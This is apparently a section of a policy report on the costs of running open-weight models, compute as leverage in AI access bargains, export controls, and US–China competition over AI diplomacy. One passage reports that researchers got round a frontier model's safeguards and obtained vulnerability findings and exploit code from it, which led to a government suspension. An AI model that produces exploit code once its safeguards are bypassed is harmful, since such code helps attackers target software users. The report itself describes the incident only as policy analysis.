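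Agents multiply the cost further because they call the model again after every step. Moonshot AI describes a project in which K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests to build one website about the chip industry. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record of its work, including 500 that it writes itself. The model takes in the whole record at every step, so its total input is:

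2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

A host can save its earlier processing of the record and reuse it. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it can reuse, and reports that over 90% of input in coding work qualifies. If 90% of the input is reused, the job costs about $6.50, roughly 310 times as much as one of the ministry's ordinary requests. A thousand of these jobs a day would cost about three times as much as all 100,000 ordinary requests.

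Hardware matters more for long autonomous projects, where frontier access seems most valuable, because they are also the most expensive to run. A state with two servers can give its officials a good assistant, but it can't run thousands of agents to search its networks for security flaws.

### Smaller models

A state that can accept slightly older capabilities needs much less hardware. Kimi K2.6, which has passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index, has one trillion weights and needs about 640 gigabytes of memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, the model runs on one server of eight H200s or on four B300s. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, has published instructions for running its predecessor on a single H200 server in *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

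Some large models can run on desktop computers. Willison (2025) relays a developer's report that the original Kimi K2, compressed to four bits per weight, ran on two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The developer called the speed "quite usable", though two desktops could not serve a whole ministry. A smaller model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a single chip.

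A mid-sized model can be much cheaper to run. Nvidia claims that its hardware can run gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for $0.02 per million tokens. At that rate, the ministry's 300 million daily tokens would cost $1,500 a year instead of $525,000. This comparison overstates the savings, because Nvidia's figure is a seller's estimate of computing costs, while the $525,000 is based on a price that includes a host's other costs and profit. Nvidia also says that software improvements alone have made the same model five times cheaper to run since its new chips went on sale.

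Running a model of any given ability has become cheaper, but the best open models have grown larger. Moonshot's largest model went from one trillion weights to 2.8 trillion in a year. A clinic that needs the equivalent of GPT-4o should see its hardware bill fall, but a government that wants to stay four months behind the frontier may have to buy more hardware with each generation. Running these near-frontier open models is the outside option that competes most directly with an offer of frontier access.

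### Where the chips are

AI chips are concentrated in a few countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a global census of the chips that public cloud companies rent out. The census sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" with hardware suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The first two names come from *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins.

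Free weights help countries in the Compute South most, because these countries may be able to run a large model that they could not train. A country in the Compute Desert gains less at first. However, the ministry's two servers would fit in one or two racks, and a government could buy them if export rules allowed it.

The census counts only public clouds, so it understates the computing power of some states by leaving out machines that governments, universities and companies keep for their own use. It can also overstate how much computing power a state controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). A foreign company and its home government may therefore have authority over a data centre on a country's own soil.

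### Power, connections and staff

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that weak grids, water shortages and poor connections hold a region back regardless of its software. This seems right for a national service, which might need as much as 11.6 megawatts before cooling. The ministry needs about 44 kilowatts with cooling, which an ordinary diesel generator can supply during a power cut, at a higher price per kilowatt-hour. The cooling has to work too, since Nvidia requires the air entering the server to stay between 10 and 30 °C.

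Hosting the model abroad protects the server from local power cuts, but power cuts and lost connections in schools, like those in the Nigerian tutoring trial, still interrupt lessons. For rural schools and clinics, a small model on a local computer may be more useful than a better one that needs a connection.

Skilled staff are harder to find than a generator. They have to match drivers, network settings and software versions, and mistakes are not always visible. The vLLM project warns that on some AMD chips, two mismatched settings can "corrupt output without an error". LMSYS describes an early version of its own software that gave answers that looked correct while errors built up inside the model. A ministry without experienced engineers might not notice either fault.

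A capable team can work around many hardware limits, however. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips that were not on the official list of supported hardware. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The machines cost $64 an hour to rent, or about $560,000 a year if they run constantly, which is close to what the ministry would pay a host by the token.

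Besides a data centre, a ministry needs digital records for the model to work on and staff who act on its good answers. Penda's clinicians often did not act on them. Running a model is a separate problem from working out how much local data a country needs to adapt it to its own languages.

### Paying a host instead

Because K3's weights are public, a government can choose among companies that run the same model. Willison found seven on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, and NVIDIA offers a hosted trial. If one host stops serving a country, the country's ministries can move to another and keep using the model they have tested. They could not do this if the developer of a closed model cut them off.

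Relying on a hosting company still brings back some of the dependence that downloading the weights avoids. Most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, so competition had not yet lowered the price. K3's licence also requires any hosting business whose group earns more than $20 million in a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some say over who can offer the model commercially. Hosts can also run short of compute. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers for this reason.

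Some work cannot go to an outside host. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that governments, banks and armed forces that have the weights can run a model offline on classified data, beyond the reach of a foreign provider. States that want a model for such work need their own machines, however cheap hosting becomes.

Cheung and Wang also interviewed a senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, who thought that publishing the largest weights changed little because most people lack the compute to use them at scale. The engineer meant a scale that could threaten China's security, which is far beyond what a ministry needs for its paperwork. Zhipu also has an interest in playing down the risks of publishing. The claim that compute is the limiting factor looks weak for everyday government work, but much stronger for national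 services, large numbers of agents and military use.

Prices for hosted models show the same pattern. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that, for work that is mostly input, the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, but the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Light use of older and smaller hosted models is now almost free, but the largest open models still cost a substantial amount to use.

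In the worked example of an access bargain, the free model was worth 80 to a state that could run it widely and 25 to one that mostly could not. If the second state can pay a host 20 to run the model, its outside option rises from 25 to 60. It still signs, because signing yields 70, but the highest cost it would accept for access falls from just under 75 to just under 40. If hosting costs less than 10, it refuses the bargain. These figures assume that the state expects the hosting to last. A government that fears sanctions might expect every major host to drop it at once, and it would then value the free model at little more than the 25 it gets from its own machines.

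## Can compute replace models as the thing bargained over?

Compute can replace models as an inducement for states that want to run AI on a large scale and have no other source of chips. It matters much less to a state that needs only a few servers, and to China, which makes its own chips. Offering chips in exchange for restraint also carries a risk that offering model access does not, because the chips that run a model for a health service can also train a new model.

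### Why chips are easier to withhold than weights

Compute is rivalrous, meaning that one user's share leaves less for everyone else. A chip serving a hospital in Nairobi can't serve a ministry in Jakarta at the same moment, but both can hold a full copy of the same model weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is partly why hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

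They also list four properties that would help a supplier in a bargain. Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, since a seller can refuse to ship them. They are quantifiable, so two governments can write a number into an agreement and send inspectors to count the chips. And a few companies dominate key steps in making them, so only a few governments have to agree to withhold supply.

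These properties are weaker on a small scale. The two servers in the earlier ministry example hold only 16 chips, and an inspector would not find them by looking for power lines. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of compute from controls.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international agreement that rests on control of hardware. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the agreement, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

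The United States could not run a bargain over compute alone. According to O'Keefe's 2024 figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The US government has since started to organise states in the supply chain through a coalition called Pax Silica.

Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run models, training for local staff, and cash. Open-weight models have probably since made subsidised access less valuable and dedicated capacity more valuable.

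"Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, but O'Keefe concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country without weapons-grade uranium loses little in civilian life, while a country without AI chips might lose tools for its hospitals and companies. This makes the threat to withhold chips stronger but also harder to justify, and it gives the other side more reason to find another seller.

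O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights. The size of this risk depends on how the supplier provides the compute.

### What the supplier can take back

| | Where the hardware is | What the supplier can withdraw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | The recipient's data centre | Future chips, repairs and support | The recipient can leave and keep the chips |
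| Cloud time | The supplier's data centre | All future use, at once | The recipient is as exposed as an API customer |
| Chips with location or usage checks | The recipient's data centre | In principle, the chips' ability to run | Usage checks are largely a proposal, and ordinary chips remain in use |

In the worked example, suppose a supplier gives the state with little compute enough to run the free model widely. This raises the model's value to the state from 25 to 80 a year, and in return the state accepts commitments that cost it 30 a year. The state signs because it gets 50 a year inside the agreement and would get 25 without it. If the supplier provides the compute as cloud time, the state drops back to 25 as soon as it leaves. But if the supplier has delivered chips, the state gets 80 a year after leaving, because it keeps the chips and no longer has to meet the commitments.

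The supplier can regain some control by delivering the chips in instalments. Suppose each chip lasts four years, the supplier replaces a quarter of the stock every year, and the value of the extra compute shrinks in line with the stock. A state that leaves just after a delivery gets 80 in the first year, then about 66, 53 and 39, and 25 from the fifth year onwards. Staying would have brought it 50 a year, so it is worse off in total only from the sixth year. The delayed loss is a weak deterrent for a government that plans three or four years ahead.

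Chips with built-in checks could be owned locally while the supplier kept some power to withdraw access. Aarne and Petrie describe a small security processor attached to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used or block uses that broke agreed rules. A simpler location check would show that a chip had left the country, but not that a data centre had switched from running models to training them.

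A recipient would worry that the supplier had hidden a way to disable the chips it provided. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and having it lock if their outputs differ. This would make secret tampering harder, but a bloc that could still influence its own processor might be able to lock the device by making the outputs differ. The design also would not cover ordinary chips already in use, so an agreement that relied on it would need a register of those chips and a way to find hidden stockpiles.

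### Chips for running models can also train them

A state that received enough chips for a national AI service could use them to exceed a limit on training compute within days. The service for two million daily users in the earlier cost estimate would need 200 to 800 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Nvidia's older H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a B300 is 2.5 times as fast and a training run achieves 40% of the maximum speed, the servers would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in two to seven days. In roughly 10 to 42 days, they could do as much computation as Epoch estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5. The ministry's two servers would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

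The state would not have to interrupt the service, because the estimate assumed that all requests arrive within eight hours, which leaves the chips idle for the other sixteen. Training only in those idle hours would reach the ceiling in three to eleven days. The state would still need fast connections between the servers, a suitable dataset and engineers who could manage the run, which many recipients lack.

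Sastry and colleagues mention one possible safeguard, a physical limit on how fast chips can communicate. Training a large model from scratch requires constant exchanges among thousands of chips, whereas inference can run on smaller, separate groups. But Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3, so a limit strict enough to prevent training might also slow the largest open models.

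Open weights also make such a limit less useful. A state that downloads a strong model can skip the original training and start with post-training. Some kinds of post-training use much of their computing to have the model attempt problems many times, and groups of chips with slow links can share that work. A supplier worried about this has good reason to offer cloud time instead and watch how the recipient uses it.

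### The American rule of November 2026

Denying a country chips achieves little if its companies can rent them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the top importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared able to rent them in those countries' data centres.

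The United States tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released on 16 November and that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and could train a model like Kimi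 K2.5 in a little over seven months.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries. The exemption for American companies favours data centres that foreign governments host but don't own. The United States would find compute from such a centre easier to withdraw than delivered chips, because it is more like cloud time.

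The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with rules that varied by tier of country, and would have controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Rescinding it also ends the control on closed weights, but does not affect open models because, as Cheung and Wang note, the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights.

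The November rule extends American claims over chips that have already left the country, but it is not an access bargain, since it offers nobody chips in return for a limit on training. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre must get authorisation if it starts using installed chips to serve restricted companies above the threshold. If the owner ignores this, Washington cannot switch the chips off, but it can refuse to sell the owner more. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

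Governments that want a steady supply of chips may respond to that threat by monitoring their own data centres. The Vanguard USA reports that shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An agreement on training limits would need much the same information. However, Malaysia was already under pressure over suspected smuggling, so its decision is weak evidence for the effect of export licences.

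A supplier also has to convince others that its rules will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal power to regulate all the computing services the rule covers. The bureau had previously advised that such services fell outside its export rules and backed a bill to give it more authority. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the House has passed such a bill, but it has not become law.

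The Diffusion Rule was formally rescinded less than two years after publication and was never in operation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended replacing it with another system of country tiers, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". Individual licences leave room for such deals. But a state asked to give up training for ten years would be right to wonder whether the next administration would keep approving its chips.

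### Huawei, efficiency and smuggling

Huawei is the most obvious rival source of AI chips, though China does not yet make enough of them to supply the world. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States. He said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity was still a constraint. Liang is well informed, but he is not a neutral source because his company needs more chips.

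At his ratio, the ministry would need 64 Huawei chips instead of 16, which China could easily spare if it wanted the ministry's goodwill. The national service would need 6,400 to 25,600, and would probably use more electricity. Each of those chips would leave one fewer for Chinese developers. The November rule may worsen this shortage for a while, because Chinese companies that lose rented Nvidia chips abroad will need more chips at home.

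The long-term outlook is less favourable to the United States. Liang also said that Chinese chips were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. Cheung and Wang point out that open weights help, because chipmakers can tune their products to a published model. Sastry and colleagues report a dispute over whether American controls have sped up China's drive for independence or China would have pursued it anyway. O'Keefe expects that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

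Efficiency gains reduce the value of a fixed amount of compute, especially for states that want the same basic service every year. If the compute needed for the same work fell by two-thirds each year, the largest version of the national service would shrink from 800 servers to about 90 in two years, and many more governments could buy it without help. But the work may become more demanding. One long job by an AI agent can cost about 310 times as much as an ordinary request, so replacing one request in 300 with such a job would roughly double the bill.

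Smuggling gives some buyers another way round a refusal. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia have also investigated, according to Global News. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which the controls cover, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. A rich state with trading networks can probably smuggle thousands of chips for some time. A poor one might smuggle the 16 chips for a ministry, but could hardly build and maintain a national service that way.

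The controls also allow sales of older chips. President Trump defended this when the rule came out, telling reporters that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Those chips will run many small and mid-sized open models well enough, so the United States can use only the best chips as leverage.

### Which states would compute move?

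The states most likely to accept limits in exchange for compute are those that want large data centres, can supply the power and staff, and have no other seller able to fill the order. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fit this description better than most. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, recommends building secure data centres with them under safeguards that stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. The two states would also be among the recipients best able to train a frontier model on the compute they received, so a supplier would want to keep control of the machines.

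Brazil, Indonesia and other populous countries might be open to a similar offer if they want national services soon and can't get enough chips from China. They could bargain hard, because each is a large market and the United States wants their help preventing chip diversion. CNAS also advises Washington to promote useful AI applications abroad so that fewer countries want frontier compute of their own. If that worked, the United States would have less to offer those countries in return for restraint.

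A small state that wants AI assistants for its civil servants would need only two servers or an account with a hosting company. An offer of compute would therefore do little to persuade it to accept inspectors and a ceiling on model training. Countries with weak grids and few engineers need compute more, but they could make little use of a shipment of chips. A hosted service with connections, staff training and local support would be a better offer, and the supplier could stop most of it if the country broke the agreement.

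The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are hard to threaten with a loss of chips because they make the chips or the equipment and materials used to produce them. Enforcing a bargain over compute would require their help, and they could ask for something in return.

China is short of chips and would gain more from American ones than almost any other state, but it is a poor candidate for this kind of deal. The United States would give its main rival the means to break a promise not to train, and China would slow its own chip industry in return for supplies that Washington has restricted repeatedly since 2022. Chips with checks that both sides trusted might make an exchange possible, but no such chips exist yet.

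## Do Chinese open-weight releases compete with conditional Western offers?

China has too few AI chips to offer more compute than the United States, but its companies have already published models that any state can download. These releases compete with American offers because they make it easier for a state to refuse the conditions Washington attaches. China gets no promise from the states that download them. For now, the two countries are competing for allies and customers. Neither is offering a full access bargain, since neither asks its partners to limit training or admit inspectors.

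### What China offers

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent body of governments based in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

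The next day President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Spread over a hundred countries, the 5,000 places would come to 50 each, and a seminar won't give an official the engineering skills to run a large model.

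The models themselves are worth much more. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, report that Xi committed China to open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good". But Chinese companies were publishing weights well before WAICO existed, and Lim and Wen doubt that they did so as part of a geopolitical strategy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* similarly argues that China arrived in Shanghai with many models but little planning. The government has since been taking advantage of them. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries how open-source AI could help their economies, according to Semafor, which calls the strategy "token diplomacy".

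### What the United States offers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members can share in investment opportunities. In return, the United States wants them to take part in joint projects and export controls and to rely less on US adversaries, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. In June, 35 countries and regions signed a looser American statement on AI cooperation.

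A separate American programme supports AI exports. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. According to Semafor, the administration wants to spread American AI selectively, to allies and partners it trusts.

| | What a state receives | What the other side asks for | What the other side can withdraw |
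|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open weights | A copy of the model | Compliance with the licence | Later releases |
| WAICO | Membership; China separately offers training places | Signature of the founding agreement | Membership benefits and future training |
| Pax Silica | A share in investment opportunities | Cooperation on supply chains and export controls | Membership and future projects |
| American closed models | Use of the model through the provider | Payment and compliance with American export rules | All use, at once |

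In August, Reuters saw an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft warns that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official confirmed that countries joining Beijing's framework would be excluded. Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send the letter or whether the text would change, and it remains unclear whether it was ever sent. China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese observers called the demand coercive.

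In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, hoping for investment and technology transfer, and helped to found WAICO three weeks later. Expelling Kazakhstan would also do some harm to the United States, which wants Kazakh minerals for its own supply chains. A poorer country with nothing comparable to offer would have more reason to take the warning seriously.

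The threat covers membership of an organisation, and a government can download Chinese models without joining anything. Japan, for example, belongs to Pax Silica, yet its government helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which turned out to be built on DeepSeek's weights. A state told to choose could leave WAICO, stay in Pax Silica and keep using Chinese models. It would lose some training places and perhaps a voice in setting standards. To make states give up more, Washington would have to demand that its partners stop using the models, which would be much harder to check than membership.

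### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreigners' access to a closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, which had stronger safeguards, was available to everyone, while Mythos went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Amazon researchers then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

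On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Companies also had to look for hidden dependence, such as internal tools that switched automatically to the newest model.

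In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it would comply but argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company later tested could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7, which is from the same family as the open-weight Kimi K2.6. If that is right, foreign attackers could still get this exploit from a Chinese competitor's model despite the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the tests covered only the flaws in one report, not everything that Fable or Mythos could do.

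Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

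### How governments and firms abroad reacted

Close allies got no better treatment than anyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but when the British government asked for an exemption, Washington told it there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). A European Commission spokesman warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", though he blamed nobody for the order (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*).

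Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, reacted more angrily, saying the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy, according to The Edge Singapore. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France pointed out that a country's ability to switch off its models overnight would also hurt the American companies trying to sell them. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have free access to frontier models so that they could protect their critical infrastructure. 24tv.ua's *Этот указ Трампа напугал мир*, which relays both leaders' remarks, adds that the summit discussed a network of "trusted partners", friendly governments and companies that would keep their access to American models even if Washington imposed new restrictions.

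Such a network would guarantee benefits to allies, and Washington could ask for something in return. European researchers disagreed about whether to seek a guarantee. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by data centre investment and credible trade threats. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada wants both approaches. She proposes that middle powers negotiate together and that European countries host American data centres in return for access agreements. By her figures, Europe has only 5% of the world's AI compute, but it has other things to trade, including the Dutch machines used to make advanced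 chips.

Most of these proposals would trade market access, land and electricity for AI, and none would include limits on training in the trade. A government that has already gained access to frontier AI by hosting data centres would have less reason to accept such limits later in return for the same access.

Businesses reacted less strongly. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI. The suspension also affected most of them only mildly, since they could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on OpenAI's. Semafor reports that the disruption strengthened China's appeal by pushing countries to seek independence from the United States. That seems plausible, but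 European and Canadian leaders mainly proposed building their own models or diversifying, and there is little evidence yet of users moving to Chinese models because of the ban.

Even so, a short suspension can affect a later bargain by changing how states judge the risk. In the worked example, a state can use a free model worth 80, but signing is worth slightly more, 82, because the state puts the chance of coercion at only 15%. Suppose the June order leads it to put the chance of losing access at 30%. With the free model to fall back on, it would lose 20 if cut off, so its expected loss rises from 3 to 6. Signing is then worth 79, and the state refuses. Without a free model, the same change would reduce the value of signing from 70 to 55, but the state would still sign because it has no alternative. These figures assume that a cut-off lasts the whole year, which is a harsh assumption given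 that the government restored access in under three weeks.

### What adoption figures count

Many people outside China use Chinese models, but the usual measures are poor evidence of how many states rely on them. Tunguz reported that open-weight models accounted for 69% of OpenRouter tokens. That figure probably includes a large Chinese share, but it also covers American and European models. It excludes governments that run a model on their own servers and anyone who buys directly from a developer. Because it counts tokens, it also gives an agent that produces long outputs more weight than a short medical query, regardless of their value to users.

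Hugging Face's download counts include models that people download but never use. The counts can also understate a model's reach, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million people counts once. They also leave out API use and copies that people get from other sites or from one another. A rising Chinese share of downloads would therefore show only that developers want to try or adapt Chinese models.

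Government projects are stronger evidence, though they are only examples. Besides the Rakuten model, Homeland Security Newswire lists a second Japanese government-funded model and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan and Singapore are rich enough to have paid for American access, so price alone is unlikely to explain their choices.

### Why a gift can hurt a competitor more than a rival offer

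China would be making a rival offer if it supplied its models only to states that accepted its conditions, but publishing the weights is not such an offer. In the worked example, the state and the American supplier each gained 65 when there was no free model. A free model worth 80 shifted 40 from the supplier to the state, and the country that published the model got none of that 40.

Suppose China instead supplied the same model only under an exclusive agreement, with conditions that reduced its value to the state by 20, to 60. Because the agreement is exclusive, the Chinese offer only sets a minimum on what the state will accept from the American supplier. The state was already getting 65, so the offer doesn't change the American deal. The American supplier keeps its 65 and China gets nothing. To win the state over, China would have to ease its conditions until its offer was worth more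 than the Americans were willing to match.

So giving the model away weakens American leverage more than offering it on restrictive terms. If Beijing mainly wants to stop Washington from setting conditions, it may accept earning nothing directly. But the effect depends on the recipient. When a state has little compute and values the free model at only 25, the supplier's gain falls from 65 to 52.5, and American chips or hosting can still attract that state.

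Giving models away also has drawbacks for China. A state that gets them whether or not it supports Beijing at the United Nations has no material reason to support it, beyond gratitude or hope of future help. And the United States can download the same weights. According to Semafor, Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks China's AI diplomacy is symbolically significant but doesn't "have much substance".

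### Do the free models have strings attached?

A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and to poor Chinese technical standards. The Chinese embassy responded that it opposes "imposing technological barriers". Critics of the Chinese models also worry about political content and reliance on future releases. These would give China different kinds of power over a recipient, only some of which it could use in a bargain.

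Standards can bring lasting influence. Chinese companies have helped shape United Nations standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries adopted. Beijing also led the drafting of international rules on automated driving, though every major car-making power backed them too. Xi has promised that WAICO will help align AI rules and technical standards as well. If those standards suit Chinese products, Chinese companies will sell more. But Beijing can't easily threaten to withdraw a published standard from one country, so standards would help China more in competing than in bargaining with other states.

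Cloud contracts are closer to the American worry. Alibaba could cut off a ministry that uses Qwen through Alibaba's data centres, much as Anthropic cut off Fable's users. If the weights are public, the ministry can move to another host. Moving will be hardest for states that lack compute and engineers, which are also the states China's offer of training is meant to attract.

Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but this has not committed the country to Chinese AI models. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT Commission, told Semafor that "America leads the pack" while China is catching up. He is developing a national model that local companies could build on using either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem more comfortable with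 Chinese models. One reporter chose these few examples, but they suggest that recipients want several suppliers and don't feel obliged to repay earlier help.

Political bias in Chinese models is a risk, but it is harder to bargain with than the terms of a contract. Chinese developers don't disclose their training data, and studies have found that their models frame some sensitive subjects in line with Beijing's views. In one test, China's position on Taiwan affected the answers of a DeepSeek-based assistant for research on semiconductor policy. The China analyst Samm Sacks replies that the models don't censor uniformly and that users can change the restrictions because they hold the weights. A skilled team can do so if it notices the bias, but a small ministry may not. China might influence what officials believe, but it could not offer to remove the bias in return for a concession without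 admitting that it was there.

China's clearest route to leverage is dependence on its later releases. Homeland Security Newswire argues that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that Beijing has considered doing so. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in June that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing weights, even if no government stops them.

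Withholding new releases would put pressure on a country slowly. The invented country described earlier gains $1 billion a year from frontier access, or $916 million from free models four months behind. If all new releases stopped for a year, its newest free model would be 16 months behind and, on the same generous assumption about the value of progress, would provide $705 million a year. The country would then be losing $211 million a year compared with uninterrupted releases, but the old model would still work, and the government would have had a year to look for another supplier, whereas the June order took Fable away in an evening. China would have even less leverage if developers elsewhere kept publishing, as Mistral does in France, because its restrictions would send users to them.

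## How independent is a national model built on someone else's open weights?

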